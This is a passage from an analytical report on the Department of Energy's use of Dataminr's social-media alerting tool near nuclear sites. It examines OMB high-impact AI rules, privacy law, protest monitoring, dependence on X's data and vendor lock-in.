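Homeland Security made the "only informs" argument in an earlier case, when it decided that a border surveillance tool did not affect rights because an agent reviewed its output. An article in Just Security, an online publication on law and national security, objected that the tool's whole purpose was to start a series of events that ended with officers finding and detaining people. A Dataminr alert also exists to start a series of events, but the comparison is weaker here because a site can end the series by telling the watch officer that nothing is wrong, and an unnecessary phone call does much less harm than a mistaken arrest.

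Critics also object to the definition itself. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called the principal-basis test "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Friedler thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

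The Dataminr tool would clearly meet Friedler's test, but so would many harmless tools, such as software that translates a weather bulletin for the same watch officer. An agency that had to write an impact assessment for every tool that met the test might well write all the assessments badly.

Some agencies have applied the high-impact label to software that does a similar job. *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* lists NexisXplore, which Customs and Border Protection uses for "Open Source and Social Media Analysis", and Critical Mention, a media-monitoring service at the Justice Department. Both agencies filed these tools under law enforcement, where the presumption of high impact explicitly covers social media monitoring. A watch officer's search for brush fires differs from an investigator's search for people, although a site's security force might use the same alerts for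 both.

On balance, DOE can reasonably leave the tool without the high-impact label if officers confirm alerts before anyone acts on them and somebody still looks for incidents the software misses. The second condition is more doubtful, because DOE wrote that the AI stands "in place of a large team". If that team would have watched for incidents, there may be nobody looking for the ones the software misses.

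### How DOE classified it

The best evidence is the revised inventory DOE posted in April 2026. FedScoop reported that the department had removed the high-impact label from "the two deployed high-impact use cases", Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. If those were the only deployed uses with the label, the Dataminr tool, which DOE says it deployed in January 2025, did not have it.

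*The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* is consistent with this. Of the nine high-impact DOE uses that name a vendor, only the two Copilot tools are deployed. Six are pilots, mostly for nuclear engineering, and one is in development. FedScoop's report also makes it unlikely that any of DOE's 20 high-impact uses without a named vendor is a deployed Dataminr tool.

The tool could still be among them if DOE recorded it as a pilot. In that case, DOE would not have had to answer the form's risk questions either.

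FedScoop and the registers do not give the Dataminr tool's label, but DOE's downloadable spreadsheet has a field for it. That field distinguishes "not high-impact" from "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact". Only the second label would require DOE to explain its reason in writing.

The tool's separate entry in the inventory is weak evidence that it is high-impact. OMB required a separate entry for anything high-impact, but most of DOE's 340 entries are not high-impact.

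Oddly, an office assistant had the high-impact label while a tool for emergency reporting near nuclear weapons sites apparently did not. Oak Ridge may have labeled Copilot as a precaution, because staff could ask it for help with almost anything, including safety work. Dropping the label may have been a fair correction, since people mostly use such assistants for drafting and searching. But it also freed DOE from the safeguards in the month they became compulsory and, according to FedScoop, left the department with no deployed AI that had to meet them. DOE did not respond to FedScoop's questions about the change.

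### What the label would require

M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. The right-hand column below suggests what each could mean for an alerting tool. DOE has not said that it does any of these things.

| Practice | What OMB requires | Possible application to Dataminr alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and a plan to reduce risks | Compare alerts with a list of known incidents near several sites |
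| Impact assessment | A written account of purpose, benefits, data, effects on the public, costs and expected savings | State the price and compare the tool with the way staff found incidents before |
| Monitoring | Continued testing and periodic human review | Record late, wrong and missing alerts, and test again when Dataminr changes the product |
| Training | Regular training on the particular system | Practise with false alerts and with incidents that produce none |
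| Human oversight | Clear accountability and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Keep another source of warnings for when the service is down |
| Appeals | Timely human review for people whom a decision harms, where appropriate | Seldom relevant, unless a site takes action against someone over a post |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Let watch officers report bad alerts easily |

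OMB expected that agencies would often buy software whose code they can't inspect. In such cases, agencies must test the software by querying the service and observing the output, or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. So the fact that Dataminr's models are private would not have exempted DOE from testing them.

Someone within the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. After an accident, the signature would identify who had decided that the tool was good enough.

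Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document these practices for their high-impact AI or safely stop using it. One of the two main exceptions OMB allows is for pilots that are small, short, and certified by the Chief AI Officer. The agency must still apply the safeguards to a pilot where practicable and, where possible, let people who interact with the system opt out.

The Chief AI Officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, but must find in writing that the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A round-the-clock emergency centre might well argue that switching off its alerts would be such an impediment. The officer can't delegate the decision, and must report any waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary.

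FedScoop found that DOE was one of the few agencies to use a waiver. The waiver covers a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. DOE waived the tool's independent review even though it had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need to do the review. DOE also filled in the other risk questions.

### What blank answers show

FedScoop found no information on risk mitigation for the Dataminr entry. Those answers were optional for tools not labeled high-impact, so the blanks don't show a lack of safeguards. But the Los Alamos entry shows that DOE answered the questions for at least one tool when it didn't have to, and it could have done the same for software it uses in emergencies.

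Agencies often leave safeguard questions blank even for AI uses they class as high-impact. They reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* tracks eight safeguards for those 445, and about 71% of the entries are blank for each safeguard. Agencies reported completed testing for 45 systems, a completed impact assessment for 37, and an established appeal process for only 16.

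These figures probably make the government look more careless than it is. The register records a blank as "not stated", never as "no". Many of the 445 systems are still in development or on trial, so agencies don't yet have to answer for them. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has 215 of the systems, told FedScoop in April that it had complied, and its updated inventory answers the questions for all 90 of its deployed high-impact systems. The register may not include that update. Its August 2026 edition still lists the two Copilot tools at Oak Ridge as high-impact, so it evidently relies on an older version of DOE's list.

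Some agencies, however, admitted to gaps. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had been using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people by their faces and fingerprints, since May 2025. FedScoop reported that the agency was still working on the app's impact assessment in January 2026.

Agencies also differ greatly in how often they use the high-impact label. Veterans Affairs applied it to 59% of its AI uses, DOE to about 9%, and the Department of Health and Human Services to two out of 447. The agencies do different work, but a health department very likely has more than two AI uses that affect health. Officials seem to interpret the definition differently, so the lack of a label is weak evidence that a tool is low-risk.

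### DOE's own checks

The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (October 2025) describes how the department identifies high-impact AI. A High-Impact AI Working Group, with members from across the department, wrote a checklist for deciding whether a use qualifies. The Chief Information Officer's staff ask for a completed checklist when they review plans to buy AI, and offices must also report high-impact uses during the annual inventory.

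When an office reports a possible high-impact use of AI, the department works with the "use case owner" to decide whether it qualifies as high-impact and to confirm that the safeguards are in place. If the owner can't provide them, the Chief AI Officer decides whether to grant a waiver or end the use. An AI Governance Board chaired by the Deputy Secretary oversees the system, though it only has to meet once a year.

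The plan relies heavily on self-reporting. The people who know a tool best usually want to keep it, and they would have extra work to do if they called it high-impact. Headquarters staff review the whole inventory before sending it to OMB, which should catch missing or inconsistent answers, but the plan does not explain how they would challenge an owner who wrongly answered "no".

DOE published the plan nine months after the tool's stated deployment date, so the plan's purchasing checklist could have affected only a renewal or a later purchase. If one of the private contractors that run DOE's sites bought the subscription, the plan does not make clear whether headquarters would have reviewed the purchase.

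A tool can also become more important after DOE has classified it. Dataminr might add predictions to the product, or a watch team might lose staff and stop searching other sources. M-25-21 requires agencies to reassess high-impact AI after significant changes, but sets no similar schedule for AI already classified as not high-impact. The Chief AI Officer can reopen a decision at any time, provided someone reports the change. DOE's plan says only that the department will develop further processes for cases that arise between inventories.

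DOE did not include the checklist in the plan. Publishing it would show how the department interprets "a principal basis" and whether it considers what happens when an alert fails to arrive.

### Safeguards that don't depend on the label

The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy approved on December 29, may cover the tool anyway. It applies to AI that produces new text, images or other content. Dataminr's software writes captions and running summaries, so a version with those functions would seem to qualify. The policy does not mention Dataminr, and FedScoop describes the tool as natural language processing, which doesn't establish whether DOE's version generates text.

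If the policy applies, users are responsible for the accuracy of any generated text they rely on and must check it as thoroughly as the risk warrants, whether or not the tool is high-impact. The policy binds federal staff, while contractors remain under other rules. A federal watch officer in Washington and a contractor's shift superintendent at a weapons plant could therefore have different duties to check the same alert.

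M-25-21 also encourages agencies to monitor the AI they buy, test it in real-world conditions and document its known limitations. These are recommendations, so DOE would not break any rule by ignoring them.

Dia Adams, the think-tank chair whom FedScoop interviewed about the tool, called for continued human involvement, which is close to what OMB requires for high-impact AI. DOE probably has that involvement in a basic sense if the alerts go to watch officers.

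Adams also wants audit trails to be mandatory, whereas OMB only asks agencies to make their monitoring of high-impact AI traceable "where possible". For DOE, a useful trail would record each alert as it arrived, when an officer opened it, the checks that followed and the decision. Without those records, someone investigating a slow response might not be able to tell whether the software missed the incident or the officer missed the alert.

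Adams's request for tests under rare conditions matters most for nuclear sites. A vendor could pass a test of "expected real-world outcomes" using a year of data on grass fires and closed roads. DOE could instead write messages about an invented chemical leak, with few witnesses and a failing phone network, and ask Dataminr to run them through its software. OMB's rules already accept that kind of test for high-impact AI, and DOE could run it without changing the tool's label.

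## What follows from relying on one company that reads public information?

DOE can test the alerts it receives, but it has little control over the data behind them. Dataminr gets much of its best-known data from X, formerly Twitter, under a contract that DOE is not part of. In 2016 Twitter used its position as supplier to stop Dataminr from serving some government customers.

### The supply of posts from X

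Twitter was once an investor in Dataminr as well as a supplier. *Twitter Has Cut Off Real-Time Alerts to U.S. Spy Agencies* (Mount, 2016) reports that Twitter owned about 5% of the company in 2016 and let no other firm search the complete stream of public posts, known as the "firehose", and sell the results.

In May 2016, the Wall Street Journal reported that Twitter had barred US intelligence agencies from Dataminr's service. Dataminr executives told the agencies that Twitter worried about appearing too close to spies. The agencies had valued the alerts, one of which reported the March 2016 Brussels attacks 10 minutes before the news media did. CIA director John Brennan publicly criticised both companies at a Senate hearing, according to *CIA Director Is ‘Disappointed’ in Twitter and Dataminr* (Wieczner, 2016).

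Twitter then also had Dataminr cut off 77 "fusion centers", offices where federal and local authorities share intelligence, and in January 2017 Dataminr dropped the Russian state broadcaster RT, Fortune (2017) reported. Yet the FBI had signed up for 200 licences two months earlier. A government body that needed the alerts could still lose them, depending on how Twitter viewed its work.

Twitter sold its stake in Dataminr before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, but Dataminr kept its access. In July 2023 a Dataminr representative told the Secret Service that the company still had "real-time access to the full stream" of public posts, according to e-mails quoted in The Intercept's *Elon Musk Fought Government Surveillance* (2024). According to the article, Dataminr pays X for this feed but copies material from other platforms' pages.

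The price and length of that contract are not public. X's standard terms give some idea of its power as a supplier, although a customer as large as Dataminr has probably negotiated better ones. X's *Developer Agreement* (2025) lets X end the agreement for any reason, suspend access without notice if the supply is "no longer commercially viable", and forbid a company from passing posts to any particular government customer. X's *Developer Policy* applies even to companies with their own written agreements, and X can change it without notice.

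A company whose access to X ends must delete the material it got from X, including anything derived from it. For Dataminr, that could include much of the archive it uses to make predictions. X also bars companies from training foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) on its posts, except for Grok, the chatbot from Musk's own AI business. Dataminr trains specialised language models on past events, so X could one day treat it as a competitor.

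X says it welcomes emergency work like DOE's, and its *Restricted use cases* gives flood rescue in Jakarta and earthquake tracking as good uses of X data. But X's standard agreement forbids passing posts to government bodies whose main functions include surveillance or intelligence gathering. DOE has an intelligence office, and sharing alerts with it could breach the agreement. It is unclear how strictly X applies this rule, since the Air Force's intelligence staff is the office behind the Pentagon's 2026 purchase from Dataminr.

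If X withdrew its data, Dataminr would still have dispatch radio, local news, aircraft signals and other platforms. It would lose many eyewitness posts, as well as posts from fire services and sheriffs announcing road closures and evacuations. Other sources would probably fill most of the gap near a city, but one sheriff's account might be the only fast source near a remote site. The loss would be hard to notice because a watch officer would just see fewer alerts.

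DOE could estimate its exposure by counting how many of its past First Alert messages near each site began with a post on X, since the messages typically include the source of the information.

### Protests in the alerts

Dataminr's software can find protests as well as brush fires, and several sets of government e-mails show the company sending alerts about peaceful demonstrations.

In 2020, Dataminr sent alerts to Minneapolis police about protests over the murder of George Floyd. One passed on a bystander's post and photo of a "peaceful protest" outside a stadium, and Dataminr's staff added the street and block. The Intercept obtained the e-mails through a public records request and reported on them in *Police Surveilled George Floyd Protests With Help From Twitter-Affiliated Startup Dataminr* (2020). It also saw an internal company schedule of dozens of upcoming protests, from Detroit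 to York, Pennsylvania. The Los Angeles police denied using Dataminr for that year's protests, but L.A. TACO reviewed e-mails showing that the department had received dozens of social media posts about them.

The US Marshals Service is a closer parallel to DOE because it, too, is a federal agency that protects buildings and people. Between April and July 2022, it received Dataminr alerts about dozens of protests, many of them for abortion rights, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Marshals Spied on Abortion Protesters Using Dataminr* (2023). Some were near courthouses or judges' homes, which the Marshals guard. Another was at a Manhattan church well over a mile from the nearest courthouse.

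It is not clear that the Marshals asked for alerts about the rallies. Their topic lists had names such as "Public Safety Critical Events" and "Federal Courthouses and Personnel Hazards_V2", and The Intercept concluded that broad settings had picked up the rallies. The settings also picked up a post from an actor's fan account, "i would destroy the met gala", which is slang for something like stealing the show. A DOE office that asked for every "disruption" within 10 km of a laboratory could collect the same kind of material by accident.

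The monitoring looks more deliberate in the most recent records, which cover October 2023 to April 2024. The Intercept (2025) reported that Dataminr alerted the Los Angeles police to more than 50 protests, at least a dozen of them in advance. Many of the protests concerned the war in Gaza. The police department's feeds included "LA demonstrations" and "Domestic Demonstrations Awareness". A Dataminr account manager also e-mailed three officers about a planned protest, with a link to a professor's post.

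Dataminr did not respond to questions about the Los Angeles records. In earlier cases, it said First Alert delivers breaking news, complies with Twitter's policies and may not be used for surveillance. A spokesperson argued in 2020 that a local newspaper would also report a blocked intersection. Twitter told Gizmodo (2020) that a third-party audit had found no surveillance, but did not explain what it counted as surveillance.

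The company's argument is convincing for an alert about a blocked intersection, which ambulance drivers need to know about, but much less so for an alert that people were sitting on a street in front of security officers. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told The Intercept that monitoring people's activities and forwarding the information to police is surveillance, whatever the company calls it. The records do not show what the police or the Marshals did with the alerts, so they are better evidence of monitoring than of harm to any particular protester.

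They also leave it unclear whether Dataminr complies with X's rules, which prohibit "tracking, alerting, or monitoring" protests. X can approve exceptions in writing, but neither company has said whether X approved one for Dataminr. Poulson writes in *Fort Meade's new contract monitoring Twitter* that Dataminr blocks searches for the word "protest", but the names of the Los Angeles feeds suggest that blocking one word does little to prevent protest monitoring.

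### Protests near nuclear sites

No public record shows DOE using Dataminr to follow protests. FedScoop reports only that the tool provides information about "incidents" around the department's sites, a term that could include protests.

The question matters because nuclear weapons sites attract protesters. For decades, activists have gathered outside Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California on the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, and police have arrested some of them for blocking the gates. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium.

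The Y-12 break-in gives DOE a serious reason to care about intruders but not much reason to read protesters' posts, because people planning a secret break-in don't usually announce it. DOE's inspector general blamed the breach on a poor response to alarms and badly maintained security equipment, problems that an outside alerting service would not have fixed.

An open demonstration can still affect an emergency response, because a crowd blocking the main gate may force a fire engine to use another. A watch officer needs to know which road is blocked and for how long, but not the names or opinions of the people on it. DOE could choose settings that would produce the same alert if football traffic blocked the road. Anyone could request the department's topic lists under the Freedom of Information Act to see what it chose, since the Marshals' e-mails showed theirs.

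### Privacy law and alerts that nobody files

Most duties in the Privacy Act of 1974 apply to a "system of records", which is a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or another personal identifier. A log of alerts sorted by site and date would not normally qualify. It could become one if staff regularly searched it for particular usernames.

One rule in the Act goes further. A federal agency may not maintain a record of how someone exercises First Amendment rights, such as free speech and assembly, with three exceptions:

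- a statute expressly authorises the record
- the person concerned authorises it
- the record is pertinent to, and within the scope of, an authorised law enforcement activity

"Maintain" includes collecting and using. In *Albright v. United States* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the rule can apply even to a record outside any system of records. The record must still be about an identifiable US citizen or permanent resident. So an alert that 200 people are at the main gate raises no problem, but a saved alert that names the organiser might.

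The Marshals have a better defence under the law enforcement exception than the Emergency Operations Center would, because the Center's job is to coordinate a response. A site's security force would also have a stronger claim to the exception than the Center. The department therefore shouldn't assume that one office may lawfully keep an alert because another may.

Even an agency that only receives alerts would find it hard to avoid storing personal data, because e-mailed alerts stay in inboxes. When The Intercept requested documents from the Marshals, they identified nearly 5,000 relevant pages and released about 800. Federal records law may also require DOE to keep an alert that prompted an official action. The safest log would record the time, place, type of source and decision, and leave out usernames unless an officer needed them.

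The E-Government Act of 2002 generally requires an agency to assess the privacy effects of new information technology before buying it, if the technology collects, maintains or disseminates information about identifiable members of the public. First Alert messages can link to a named person's post, so DOE has good reason to do an assessment even if it never builds a database. FedScoop's article doesn't mention an assessment.

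### What a watchlist reveals

To send the right alerts, Dataminr has to know which places and topics a customer cares about. Much of this information is harmless for DOE to share. Pantex and Los Alamos are on ordinary maps, and nobody would be surprised that the department worries about fires there.

Changes to the list are more sensitive. If an officer temporarily added alerts for accidents and road closures along 80 km of a highway, someone who saw the change might guess that NNSA was about to move weapons material along it. New alerts around an ordinary office building could reveal a backup operations centre, and new alerts about one chemical could point to a weakness at a plant. There is no evidence that DOE has entered any such alerts.

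The Los Angeles account manager's e-mail shows that Dataminr's employees, as well as its software, can have information about what a customer wants. Newer features could reveal more. Harper describes an AI agent that helps users write their watchlist settings, and a user might tell it why a place matters. X's standard terms also require a company to tell X about each government customer and each new use of X's posts, so some of this information may reach X.

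DOE could reduce the risk by requesting every alert for a state and picking out the relevant ones on its own computers. Dataminr would then learn that the department was interested in New Mexico, but not which road it was watching. DOE would need some extra software and would lose the urgency labels that take the customer's locations into account.

First Alert is a cloud service that Dataminr hosts, according to a purchasing notice from NDDES, North Dakota's emergency services department. The federal government usually checks the security of such services through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which assesses them against a common set of requirements. These are stricter for systems where a breach would do more harm. Each agency then issues its own "authorization to operate" and can reuse the FedRAMP evidence.

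Neither FedScoop's article nor the Pentagon's award notice gives Dataminr's FedRAMP status, but FedRAMP's public marketplace lists authorised services and their levels. FedScoop also does not report on DOE's own, separate authorisation for the tool. Even a strict authorisation would mainly show that Dataminr protects its systems well. Its staff could still see a customer's settings where their work required it, so DOE should keep anything truly secret out of them.

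### Could DOE buy from someone else?

Government buyers have given very different impressions of how many alternatives there are.

| Buyer | Purchase | Reason given, or result |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, November 2016 | One-year contract for 200 licences | Dataminr was the only company able to meet its needs |
| North Dakota, undated | No competition | Dataminr was the only certified Twitter partner with an event detection product for the public sector |
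| West Virginia, undated | No competition | No other product could work with its existing platforms |
| Pentagon, August 2026 | Open competition | Eight offers |
| Defense Information Systems Agency, September 2026 | Planned without competition | Combine and upgrade existing licences |

An agency writes this kind of notice to justify skipping a competition, so it naturally presents the alternatives as poor. North Dakota's reason is also narrow. It depends on a partnership with one platform, Twitter, and the state ruled out tools that rely on Boolean logic (keywords joined by "and", "or" and "not") because they had given poor results. That was a fair complaint about keyword tools, but it wouldn't apply to a rival that used AI without having the same status at Twitter.

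The notice from the West Virginia Division of Administrative Services comes closer to describing lock-in, where switching suppliers becomes so difficult that a customer stays even if something better is available. If other products can't work with the systems a state already owns, the state's earlier purchases are part of the obstacle.

The Pentagon's competition is better evidence that alternatives exist, because eight companies bid, though it does not show that the other seven had good products. The Air Force committed about $46.5 million of the $318 million at award, according to ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. The solicitation planned a first period followed by four one-year options. If the final contract kept that structure, the Pentagon can end it well before June 2031.

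The Air Force also seems to have tested the bidders. The Department of Defense's *HAF/A2 Publicly Available Information (PAI) Alerting Services* (2026) set a 72-hour monitoring period, from April 23 to 25, and refers to a "timeliness evaluation" of data files that bidders submitted. The Air Force probably compared how quickly each system reported the same events. The public evidence on Dataminr's speed includes no independent comparison of this kind. DOE could ask the Air Force for the results, although three days would include few events like a serious accident at a remote plant.

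Winning a competition can also make later purchases less competitive. Weeks after the Air Force award, the Defense Information Systems Agency's *Dataminr, Inc. First Alert Advanced* (2026) announced a plan to negotiate only with Dataminr for 50 licences, with an option for up to 21 more. The agency already used the company's software and wanted the new version. The plan is therefore stronger evidence of the convenience of staying with a supplier than of the quality of its competitors.

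OMB addressed this problem in Memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the purchasing counterpart to M-25-21. It tells agencies to seek competition and to write contracts that protect against lock-in, including through knowledge transfer from the vendor, the ability to move data and models elsewhere, and clear licensing and pricing terms. Contracts must also bar vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent, which would help protect a watchlist.

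The memorandum covers solicitations issued from about the end of September 2025, and renewals and extensions after that date. DOE's original purchase was too early to be covered, but if the department bought a one-year subscription in January 2025 and extended it in January 2026, the extension should have been.

The ability to move a model matters little for an alerting service, because DOE could not run Dataminr's software itself. The department would benefit more from owning a complete copy of its past alerts, its settings and its officers' notes on which alerts were right. With those, it could set up a competitor's product quickly and compare the two on the same sites. Running another product for a month before each renewal would also be sensible. It would take some money and staff time, but DOE would learn in advance whether it could switch.

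### Does choosing the news amount to deciding?

In FedScoop's article, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety agreed that automation can make government much more efficient, but warned that deferring decisions to AI gives the companies that set its values "an unjust amount of power".

This does not fit DOE's tool very well if taken literally. Dataminr reports that something may have happened, and people at the site decide whether it is an emergency. The company's values also matter little when the event is a brush fire, since almost everyone would agree that a watch officer near a weapons plant should hear about it.

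Dataminr decides what counts as an event, how urgent it is and how to describe it. During the 2020 protests, it instructed staff in internal documents to look for property damage, "widespread arson or looting", lethal force by either side, and police shootings that people might see as racially biased. Those are reasonable things to report, but a different list would have given customers a different picture of the same events. Hausenloy's concern is therefore more relevant to alerts about crowds than to alerts about fires, though it would apply to both if DOE's staff relied on Dataminr alone.

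How Dataminr words a caption can matter as much as which events it reports. Talia Jane, a journalist whose posts appeared in the Los Angeles police's alerts, told The Intercept that Dataminr had blamed protesters for closing a Manhattan road when the police had closed it. Guards at the gate of a nuclear weapons plant might respond differently to an alert that protesters had closed a road than to one that police had closed it.
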